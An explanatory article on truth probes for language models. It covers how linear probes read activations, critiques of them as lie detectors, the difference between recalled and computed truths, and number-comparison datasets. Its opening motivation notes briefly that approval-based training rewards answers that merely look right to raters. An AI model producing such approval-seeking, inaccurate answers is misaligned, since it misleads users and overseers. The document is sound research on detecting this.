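# Computed and recalled truth in language models: number comparisons and arithmetic as tests of truth probes

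## Truth probes and the statements they are trained on

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether the statement the model is processing is true. One reason to build such probes is that a model's output is an unreliable guide to the information inside it, as *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) pointed out. Training on human text leads a model to reproduce human mistakes, and training on human approval rewards answers that look right to raters, whether or not they are correct. If true and false statements produce different internal activity, a probe might detect the difference even when the output is wrong.

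Many of the statements that researchers use to train truth probes are facts about the world, such as "The city of Paris is in France". To judge that statement, the model needs an association it stored during training. Other statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" or "37 + 15 = 52", contain the numbers needed to work out whether they are true. Researchers label both kinds true or false, but the shared labels don't establish that a probe finds the same thing inside the model in both cases.

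### Layers, positions and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using that vector and the ones at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to assign a probability to each possible next token.

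An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used two Meta models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, which each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, and a probe usually takes one of them as input.

Probes read the activation at the end of a sentence because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", the activation at "The" therefore contains nothing about "round". Only the last position receives information from the whole sentence, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

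In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled example statements, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for its label. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, swapping in a single stored activation each time, and measured how far this shifted the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE.

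Three places mattered: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the very end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark took the end of the statement as the likely place for a representation of its truth, and they used activations at the full stop as input to their probes, from layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. Activations at the last word were less suitable because they sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or not. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they saw information about the statement collect at the full stop for city statements but not for Spanish translations.

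Truth probes tend to work best on the middle layers. Azaria and Mitchell got their highest accuracy on ready-made statements from layer 20 of OPT-6.7b and layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7b, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports a peak in the middle layers across its models.

### How researchers train a probe

To train a truth probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model one at a time, store the chosen activation for each, and fit a classifier to predict the label from the activation. They hold back some statements, often a fifth, to test the probe. This process does not change the model, and the probe never receives the text.

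Logistic regression is the standard choice. It computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\theta$ is a vector of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant and $p(x)$ is the probability that the statement is true. With $y = 1$ for a true statement and $y = 0$ for a false one, fitting means choosing $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of $-[\,y \log p(x) + (1-y)\log(1-p(x))\,]$ over the training statements as small as possible. The vector $\theta$ is then a candidate truth direction: the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. Marks and Tegmark subtract the average activation from their data beforehand and leave out $b$. The attraction of a linear formula is its weakness. If something this simple can sort true from false, the information was easy to extract.

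The mass-mean probe does away with fitting. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p_{\mathrm{mm}}(x) = \sigma(\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}^\top x)$$

Marks and Tegmark proposed the difference of means because logistic regression can classify well and still find the wrong direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Truth shifts an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood shifts it by (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature adds $s$ times (1, 1), with $s$ varying widely from statement to statement. True statements then sit at $(1+s,\ s)$ and false ones at $(-1+s,\ s)$. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which classifies every statement correctly because true statements score 1 and false ones −1, whatever $s$ is. But truth does not shift activations along (1,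 −1). The difference of means recovers the correct direction, (1, 0), but misclassifies some statements where $s$ is large.

Marks and Tegmark correct for this when the test statements come from the same set as the training statements. They use $\sigma(\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages, and prove that this matches the direction logistic regression finds when the data are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. On a different set of statements, they use the plain version without $\Sigma^{-1}$. In practice, the methods have fairly similar accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that logistic regression and another linear method, the support vector machine, were the most accurate, while mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate and a small neural network was weaker.

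Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. It takes pairs of statements that cannot both be true, such as a sentence and its negation, and looks for a direction that assigns them probabilities that are far apart and add up to one. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so researchers have to settle that separately.

### Measuring and picturing the result

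A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". For example, if a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false statements 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, it classifies four of the six correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and five with a cut-off of 0.35.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The example has nine such pairs, and the true statement scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value of 0 means the probe separates the two classes completely but has the sign wrong. Values well below 0.5 do occur in experiments. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual set of lies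 had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements.

Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to show activations with thousands of dimensions on a two-dimensional plot. PCA finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using the labels.

### The first probes and their critics

Burns and colleagues defined their problem broadly enough to include arithmetic. Their examples of questions with a definite answer included "Is 22+59=237?", which they called procedural, and the factual "Are cats mammals?". Their ten test sets covered subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, but not arithmetic. Averaged over five models, contrast-consistent search reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A logistic regression with access to the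 labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search held steady.

Azaria and Mitchell used supervised learning. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they took a true statement from a table and made false ones by substituting a value from another row. They trained a small neural network as a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b about the statements directly, with a few worked examples, was barely more accurate than guessing. Later work mostly turned to linear probes, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes.

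Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods on a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and tested them on sentences containing "not". Supervised probes trained without the science statements classified the original versions of those statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. This is worse than chance, so the probes were detecting something, but it tended to give the wrong answer when a statement contained "not". A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%.

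Contrast-consistent search did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the non-linear version gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the method's requirements just as well as detecting truth does. A note in the 2024 journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, limits this explanation, because linear probes could not separate negated from ordinary sentences but still converged on directions unrelated to truth.

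The two philosophers also argued that better engineering would not fully solve the problem. A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements that are plainly true or plainly false. In such a set, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "true and easy to verify online", so the probe may have learned any of these. Training without labels and requiring consistency instead doesn't help, because properties other than truth also meet that requirement. For any property, the probability that a statement is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, equals one. A probe can also make good predictions from information in the activations that plays no part in what the model does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, still fault the assumptions behind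 existing probes and propose a different kind of classifier.

### Marks and Tegmark's suite of statements

Marks and Tegmark, who revised their paper in 2024, thought the data caused part of the trouble with truth probes. Earlier statement sets were often confusing, ambiguous or complicated, so a probe might fail because a statement was unclear, because the model didn't know the fact, or because the model had no truth direction. They wanted to know whether a model has a single representation of truth for statements that differ in subject and structure. Hard questions would make this difficult to test, so they chose statements that their models could very likely get right and that nobody would dispute.

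They also limited "truth" to the factual correctness of a declarative statement. This excludes correct answers to questions, sincerity, and obedience to an instruction such as "answer this incorrectly". Every statement in a set follows one template on one subject, so that little varies except truth. Other variation comes from differences between sets. The following six sets matter most here.

| Set | Template | Example |
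|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) |
| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | The city of Paris is not in France. (false) |
| Spanish–English translations | The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[English word]'. | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. (true) |
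| Larger than | x is larger than y. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) |
| Smaller than | x is smaller than y. | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. (true) |

Marks and Tegmark built the recalled-fact sets carefully. For the cities, they kept places with more than 500,000 inhabitants, dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list, and wrote one true and one false statement for each. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would more often have been true than false, and a probe could have learned that. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words that could be translated well in several ways. These precautions seem to have worked reasonably well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examined the suite, trained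 classifiers on the wording alone and found that they performed close to chance on most of the sets.

The negated sets address Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism directly and help separate truth from likelihood. In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a statement's text correlates with its truth for cities (r = 0.85) and translations (r = 0.95). On the negated sets, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that tracked likely text would therefore do well on the plain sets and badly on their negations.

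The number comparisons pair number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Marks and Tegmark describe them as very different in structure from the rest of the suite, and their labels are indisputable. The two comparison sets are opposites of each other without using "not", since changing "larger" to "smaller" flips the truth value. The comparisons also help distinguish truth from a rival feature that Marks and Tegmark took seriously, "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. That feature would separate true city statements from false ones, but it is hard to see how it could separate "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" from "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one", because the same two numbers are equally closely associated in both.

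As Marks and Tegmark concede, these tests don't separate truth from common belief, because every true statement in the suite is also uncontroversial. They included the number comparisons for variety, not to compare calculation with memory. But they listed "accurate factual recall" among the things a mid-sized model might represent instead of truth in general. A direction that represents factual recall could pass every test built from cities and Spanish words, and there would be no reason to expect it to work on numbers.

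## What makes a truth computed rather than recalled

A language model recalls a truth when it can judge a statement using an association, stored in its weights, between the particular things the statement names. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. One such association is between Paris and France. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model memorises a fact like this as a specific piece of information, but not as a specific string of words.

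A computed truth is one that the model determines by applying an operation to values given in the statement. A model that can add does not need to have seen 37 and 15 together to judge "37 + 15 = 52", so its ability should extend to combinations it has never seen.

Both definitions describe how a model determines whether a statement is true, so we can't tell from the statement's wording which one applies. One model might recall a sum that another computes, and a single model might be able to do both. Calling a set of statements "computed" therefore assumes something about the model.

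### A test for each

A simple test for recall is to replace real names with invented ones. If a statement places an invented city in France, a model that relies on recall has no stored association to use and can only guess, perhaps from the sound of the name. A stored fact about Paris doesn't help with the invented city, but a model that can add 37 and 15 should also be able to add 38 and 16.

To test for computation, researchers can compare combinations that appeared in training with combinations they held back. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) does this with grammar instead of arithmetic. Because the rules behind the sequences are known, researchers can calculate that a model that has learned the grammar perfectly and nothing else would score −14.51 bits. A model that has learned nothing would score 0. If the scores on familiar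 and held-out sequences move towards −14.51 together, the model is learning the grammar. If the scores on familiar sequences fall below −14.51, the model must also have stored particular combinations, because perfect knowledge of the grammar can't lower the score any further.

This test is hard to run on the arithmetic of an ordinary language model because the training text is enormous and often secret. Small numbers make it harder still. The 90 two-digit numbers form only 8,100 ordered pairs, compared with 810,000 for three-digit numbers. A model with billions of weights could plausibly store all the two-digit sums, so a perfect score on them wouldn't show that it had calculated anything.

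Even a good held-out test has a limit, as Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue. They borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All of their past answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

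A person who follows addition answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and a person who follows quus answers 5. More test questions would rule out this version of quus, but there is always another version that differs from addition just beyond the largest number tested.

Barman and his colleagues found something similar in practice. Their models added numbers almost perfectly up to the lengths used in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none removed the collapse. They argue that a system that had the rule but ran short of memory or precision should get worse gradually, so they take the sudden drop as evidence that the models never acquired the rule.

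A model that correctly adds pairs of numbers it has never seen isn't looking up the answers, even if it fails on numbers longer than those it trained on. For truth probes, the ability only needs to carry over to new combinations within some range, and a claim that a model computes should state that range.

### Hard cases

Simple arithmetic statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 × 8 = 56" may be recalled rather than computed, because they must appear very often in training text. People memorize multiplication tables, and a model could likewise link "7 × 8" to "56" as it links Paris to France. If that link is enough to settle whether the statement is true, it is a recalled truth. The model may also be able to multiply 7 by 8, but we can't tell from a correct answer which method it used.

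"Paris has more inhabitants than Lyon" fits neither definition. The statement doesn't give the populations, so the model has to get them from its weights. The comparison, however, would work for any two cities whose populations it has stored, including pairs that it has never seen compared. (Paris is actually a poor choice for testing this, because a model can skip the comparison if it has stored the fact that Paris is the largest city in France. Dortmund and Essen would be better.)

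A negated fact, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", requires recall followed by a reversal, which isn't trivial for every model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar, but the same simple probes did much better on the stronger model. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures with negation were due more to the models than to the probes.

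To judge two facts joined by "and", a model has to recall both and then combine them. Counting adds more steps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". The model has to recall five locations, keep a count and compare the total with 2. The locations come from memory, but the same counting procedure would work for any list of cities. A list of two cities allows a shortcut, because "exactly 2" then means "both". The paper includes a set of two-city statements to test whether models use this shortcut, and its probing results suggest that they do.

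The following table sorts these examples by where the inputs come from and what the model has to do with them.

| Statement | Source of the inputs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Weights | Nothing further |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Weights | A reversal |
| Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Weights | Combining two results |
| Paris has more inhabitants than Lyon. | Weights | A comparison |
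| Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. | Weights | A count and a comparison |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | Statement | A comparison |
| 37 + 15 = 52 | Statement | An addition and a check against 52 |
| (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Statement | Three operations and a check against 13 |

It is better to treat the source of the inputs and the number of steps as two separate questions. A strict split between recalled and computed truths has no place for the four rows between the plain city fact and the number comparison. A single scale from recall to computation doesn't work either, because the five-city count would sit closer to computation than "37 + 15 = 52", since it takes more steps, even though it depends entirely on memory. Poulis and colleagues take a similar approach. They measure difficulty by counting operations and rank statements only within a group, so they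 never have to decide whether a count of cities is harder than a sum.

The usual comparison between city facts and number statements changes both where the inputs come from and whether the model has to do something with them. If a probe trained on cities fails on sums, either change could explain it. Conjoined and counted facts add steps while the inputs still come from memory. "Paris has more inhabitants than Lyon" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" require the same operation, but the model has to recall the numbers for the first and is given them in the second.

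### Truths that depend on the prompt

Inputs can also come from earlier text in the prompt. "The children are wet" is neither true nor false until we know which children it refers to, and it is true after "Four children are playing in some water". This differs from a computed truth, because no earlier sentence can make 37 + 15 equal 53. Some statements require both context and computation. After "Anna had 37 apples and bought 15 more", checking "Anna has 52 apples" requires taking both numbers from the prompt and adding them.

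In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how truth probes respond to such premises. One of their datasets pairs a description of a picture with a second statement that the description supports or contradicts. They trained probes on the second statements alone and then added the descriptions. A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B gave an average score of 0.50 without a description, 0.67 with a supporting description and 0.31 with a contradicting one. So the probe was sensitive to context, although its training examples had none. Some of the difference in scores may come from the wording of the second statements, which is known to give away part of the answer.

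But the probe's score did not respond sensibly to the context. When the prompt called the description incorrect, the averages were 0.71 and 0.28, almost the same as before. An unrelated description or random characters moved the score about as much as the real description had. Training the probe with descriptions present reduced these errors to between a half and three-quarters of the real description's effect.

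Schouten and colleagues also shifted a premise's activations in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the probe's direction, then measured the score of a statement that followed from the premise. The score fell by up to about ten percentage points, which suggests that the model uses this direction when it draws on the premise.

*How Context Shapes Truth* measures the effect as the angle between two directions. Each direction is the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion of the same statement, one taken with context and the other without. The two directions are nearly at right angles in the early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but the angle never reaches zero. The angle is consistently larger when the context contradicts what the model has stored than when the context agrees with it.

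A probe's score for a number statement may therefore depend partly on the text before the statement, even though that text has no bearing on the arithmetic. Two sets of statements are comparable only if the prompts containing them are also comparable.

### Mathematics as a subject

A statement's subject doesn't determine whether a model computes or recalls its truth, even in mathematics. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* sorts its statements by type of truth. Its logical set includes "99 < 100", with "99 < 90" as the false counterpart, and also the definition of a contrapositive, which a model could recall from any logic textbook. Its definitional set includes the fact that a triangle has three sides, which is mathematical but surely recalled.

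Some computed truths are not mathematical. A model can judge whether "apple" comes before "pear" in alphabetical order by comparing letters in the statement. A finding about "logical truth" or "mathematical truth" is therefore not enough to support a conclusion about computation.

### Do models remember their sums?

Whether models actually compute their arithmetic is an empirical question. An early attempt to answer it came from Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They studied GPT-J-6B, a model whose 800-gigabyte training text is public, and counted how often each number appeared in it. Then they asked the model to multiply and add, using common numbers below 100 as the first operand and numbers from 1 to 50 as the second. They defined a performance gap:

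$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\%} - \text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}$$

With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first operand was common than when it was rare. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. The gaps grew to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition when Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first operand appeared within a few words of the correct answer.

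"Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning" argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24, whichever is more common in its training text. GPT-J's accuracy on those two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points. But this doesn't show that the model had stored the products. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, and a model might represent numbers it has met more often more precisely and still calculate with them. The gap almost disappeared when the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. So frequency mattered much less when the model was good at the operation, as we might expect if the model used a mixture of procedures and stored answers.

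Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind individual answers. Retraining a model without each document would be the direct way to do this, but it is far too expensive. They estimated the result with an influence function:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

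Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L(x, \theta)$ is its error on document $x$, and $f$ measures how probable the model makes the answer. The gradient of $L$ gives the direction in which the document pulls the weights. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, accounts for how far the weights would move, and the gradient of $f$ converts that movement into a change in the answer's probability.

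Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents in this way for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope between two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

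For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of a random subset of the documents found intermediate steps in some ranked outside the top 500, so the missing answers weren't simply absent from the documents. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Many of the influential documents explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

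This is the best evidence here that models treat facts and calculations differently, but it has gaps. The documents were a small sample of the training text, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample could have missed the documents most important for arithmetic, though they think this unlikely. A result like 3 × 7 = 21 may also occur in so many documents that none of them has much influence alone, even if the model has memorised it.

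The models also wrote out their working before answering, which a model can't do when it reads "37 + 15 = 52" for a truth probe. Written working gives a model another way to reach an answer. According to *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), small models often answer by copying a number from the reasoning they have just written. They also did this on problems with newly generated numbers, so memorised answers can't explain it.

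Merullo and colleagues measured the curvature of a model's weights, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over a large amount of text, curvature is high for directions that many inputs use and low for directions that matter to only a few. When they removed low-curvature components from three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B, the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

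They then tested the edited model on other tasks and compared its accuracy with that of the original.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Removing the components linked to memorisation harmed arithmetic even more than it harmed factual recall. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

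Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for this result and don't choose between them: the model may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate them using precise directions in its weights that little else depends on. The edit would damage arithmetic in either case. The sheep problem fits both explanations, since a model might lose the stored sum or make a mistake in adding the tens. The results do undermine the idea that arithmetic belongs with general reasoning and apart from factual recall. The table also supports treating the source of the inputs as a separate question, because accuracy on factual questions held up much better when the prompt supplied the source text.

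Later work gives some support to the view that models calculate. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examined units in three Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights, that respond to simple patterns in a problem, such as two identical operands. The units responded to largely the same patterns whether the problem was in symbols, words or code, with less agreement for division. There would be little reason to expect this if the models had only memorised strings like "37 + 15 = 52". The finding doesn't rule out a stored table of results that the model can reach from any wording.

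In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), accuracy fell sharply as the digits of a problem required more work to multiply, whether the model received the problem as text, an image or audio. We would expect this if the model works through steps and sometimes makes mistakes. But harder problems generally have longer numbers, which are also rarer in training text, so the result has some of the same ambiguity as Razeghi and colleagues' gap.

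A model usually gets arithmetic with small numbers right, but it may have memorised the answers. Using larger numbers in a test set makes memorisation less likely but errors more common. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that language models remain unreliable at arithmetic and that commercial systems often pass larger calculations to a separate tool. When a model gets a sum wrong, the label "true" is still correct for the equation but doesn't match the model's answer, so a probe that disagrees with the label may be reading the model accurately.

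## Number comparisons and what a probe can read from them

Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons should be easy for a model to judge. But within each set, truth depends entirely on whether the first number is bigger than the second, so a probe can score well without detecting truth.

### How Marks and Tegmark built the sets

Marks and Tegmark used the number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out sixty, seventy, eighty and ninety. Each of the remaining 45 numbers combines one of five tens words ("fifty" to "ninety") with one of nine units words ("one" to "nine"). Each set has one statement for every ordered pair of different numbers, or 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. Half of them, 990, are true, because swapping the two numbers makes a true statement false and a false one true.

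The range is narrow because models space numbers unevenly. Marks and Tegmark found that the first-generation LLaMA-13B represents the size of a number along a line, with one and ten considerably further apart than fifty and sixty. If the sets had included every number from 1 to 99, the main directions in a PCA plot would have tracked the sizes of the numbers instead of truth. Restricting the range avoided this, but it also means that results from these sets apply only to a small range of two-digit number words.

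The comparisons avoid the link between likely and true text that affects the city statements. In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark report that the probability of a statement's text is roughly uncorrelated with its truth in both comparison sets. For example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", although only the second is true.

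### The two sets in models of different sizes

Marks and Tegmark used PCA to plot the larger-than and smaller-than sets together for three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the 7B model, statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in each set, but the direction from false to true in one set was opposite to that in the other. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both sets.

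*The Geometry of Truth* suggests that small models represent surface features of a text and that larger models represent more abstract properties, perhaps including truth. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and layer matters as well as size. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it a little later, and the same later still. A plot of the comparison sets at one layer might therefore show a model partway through a similar change.

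Marks and Tegmark also published an interactive data explorer with plots for LLaMA-13B. In the larger-than set, one axis separates true statements from false ones. A second axis runs along both groups and seems to track the absolute difference between the two numbers, so "Ninety-nine is larger than fifty-one" and the false "Fifty-one is larger than ninety-nine" lie towards the same end. According to the first version of the paper, this second axis accounts for more of the variation than the truth axis does.

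Surprisingly, true and false statements about close numbers, such as sixty-one and sixty-two, were as well separated as those about numbers far apart. If the activations contained only the signed difference $x - y$, we would expect true and false statements about close numbers to lie near each other, because their differences are close to zero.

Marks and Tegmark didn't know why the smaller-than set looked less well separated in two dimensions, but adding a third dimension improved the separation. The reason may be that models handle "smaller" less well than "larger". *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models tend to be less accurate when asked for the smaller of two entities than for the larger, though the gap shrinks in bigger models.

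### Why the directions can be opposite

Marks and Tegmark explain the opposite directions by supposing that a model represents truth alongside another feature that correlates positively with truth in one set and negatively in the other. PCA picks out whichever feature varies more, so the two sets separate along the same direction if that feature is truth and in opposite directions if it is the other one. In their example, the sets are cities and negated cities, and the other feature might be the close association between a city and its country.

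For number comparisons, the obvious candidate is "the first number is bigger". The four statements below use the same two numbers.

| Statement | Is the first number bigger? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one. | Yes | Yes |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | No | No |
| Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one. | Yes | No |
| Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | No | Yes |

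A "larger than" statement is true exactly when its first number is bigger. A probe trained on the larger-than set could therefore score perfectly on that set by detecting whether the first number is bigger. It would then get every statement in the smaller-than set wrong, because those statements are true when the first number is smaller.

A simple model makes this more precise. Let $f$ be 1 if the first number is bigger and −1 if it is smaller. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose that, once we subtract the average activation of its set, each statement's activation is

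$$a = f\,u + t\,v + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions, $u$ for "the first number is bigger" and $v$ for truth. In the larger-than set $f = t$, and in the smaller-than set $f = -t$. The mass-mean directions are then

$$\theta_{\text{larger}} = 2(v + u), \qquad \theta_{\text{smaller}} = 2(v - u)$$

and the angle $\alpha$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{|v|^2 - |u|^2}{|v|^2 + |u|^2}$$

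If $u$ is three times as long as $v$, the cosine is −0.8 and the two directions are about 143 degrees apart, so they would look nearly opposite on a plot. If $v$ is three times as long as $u$, they are about 37 degrees apart. If the lengths are equal, they are at right angles. On this account, the 13B and 70B models could represent the same two features and differ only in how strongly they represent each one.

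Researchers can recover both features from real activations by adding and subtracting the two directions, because $\theta_{\text{larger}} + \theta_{\text{smaller}} = 4v$ and $\theta_{\text{larger}} - \theta_{\text{smaller}} = 4u$. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this with the truth directions for plain and negated facts. Their sum gives a general truth direction, and their difference gives one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

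Marks and Tegmark considered two other explanations in the first version of their paper. One is that the model represents truth separately for each type of statement. This doesn't fit the opposite directions very well, because two unrelated directions in LLaMA-13B's 5,120-dimensional activation space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Opposite directions suggest a single feature whose relation to truth has flipped.

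The other explanation is that the model has no truth direction, only features that happen to correlate with truth in a particular set. This is harder to rule out from the comparisons alone, since a feature for "the first number is bigger" would by itself produce exactly opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark reject this explanation mainly because their probes transfer between very different sets, including from number comparisons to Spanish translations, which contain no numbers to compare. They acknowledge some remaining uncertainty.

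### A classifier that sees only the words

If a classifier can predict the labels from the wording of the statements, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, tests for this in *How High Is 0.6?* with a text-only baseline, which doesn't use a language model. The baseline breaks each statement into single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters. It weights each piece by how often it occurs in the statement and how rare it is across the set.

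Garg then fits a linear classifier, two versions of gradient-boosted decision trees and a small neural network to these pieces, and uses whichever does best on a validation portion of the training data.

The results for four of Marks and Tegmark's sets are below. Guessing gives about 0.50 on each.

| Set | Accuracy of text-only baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
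| Spanish–English translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Larger than | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Smaller than | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |

The baseline can learn to compare numbers almost perfectly, but it can't learn which country Baghdad is in from statements about other cities. The linear classifier was the best of the candidates on both comparison sets. Garg calls the baseline's accuracy the "floor" and the gap between it and the highest possible accuracy the "headroom". For the larger-than set, the headroom is only 0.01, or about four statements if researchers test a probe on a fifth of the set (396 statements).

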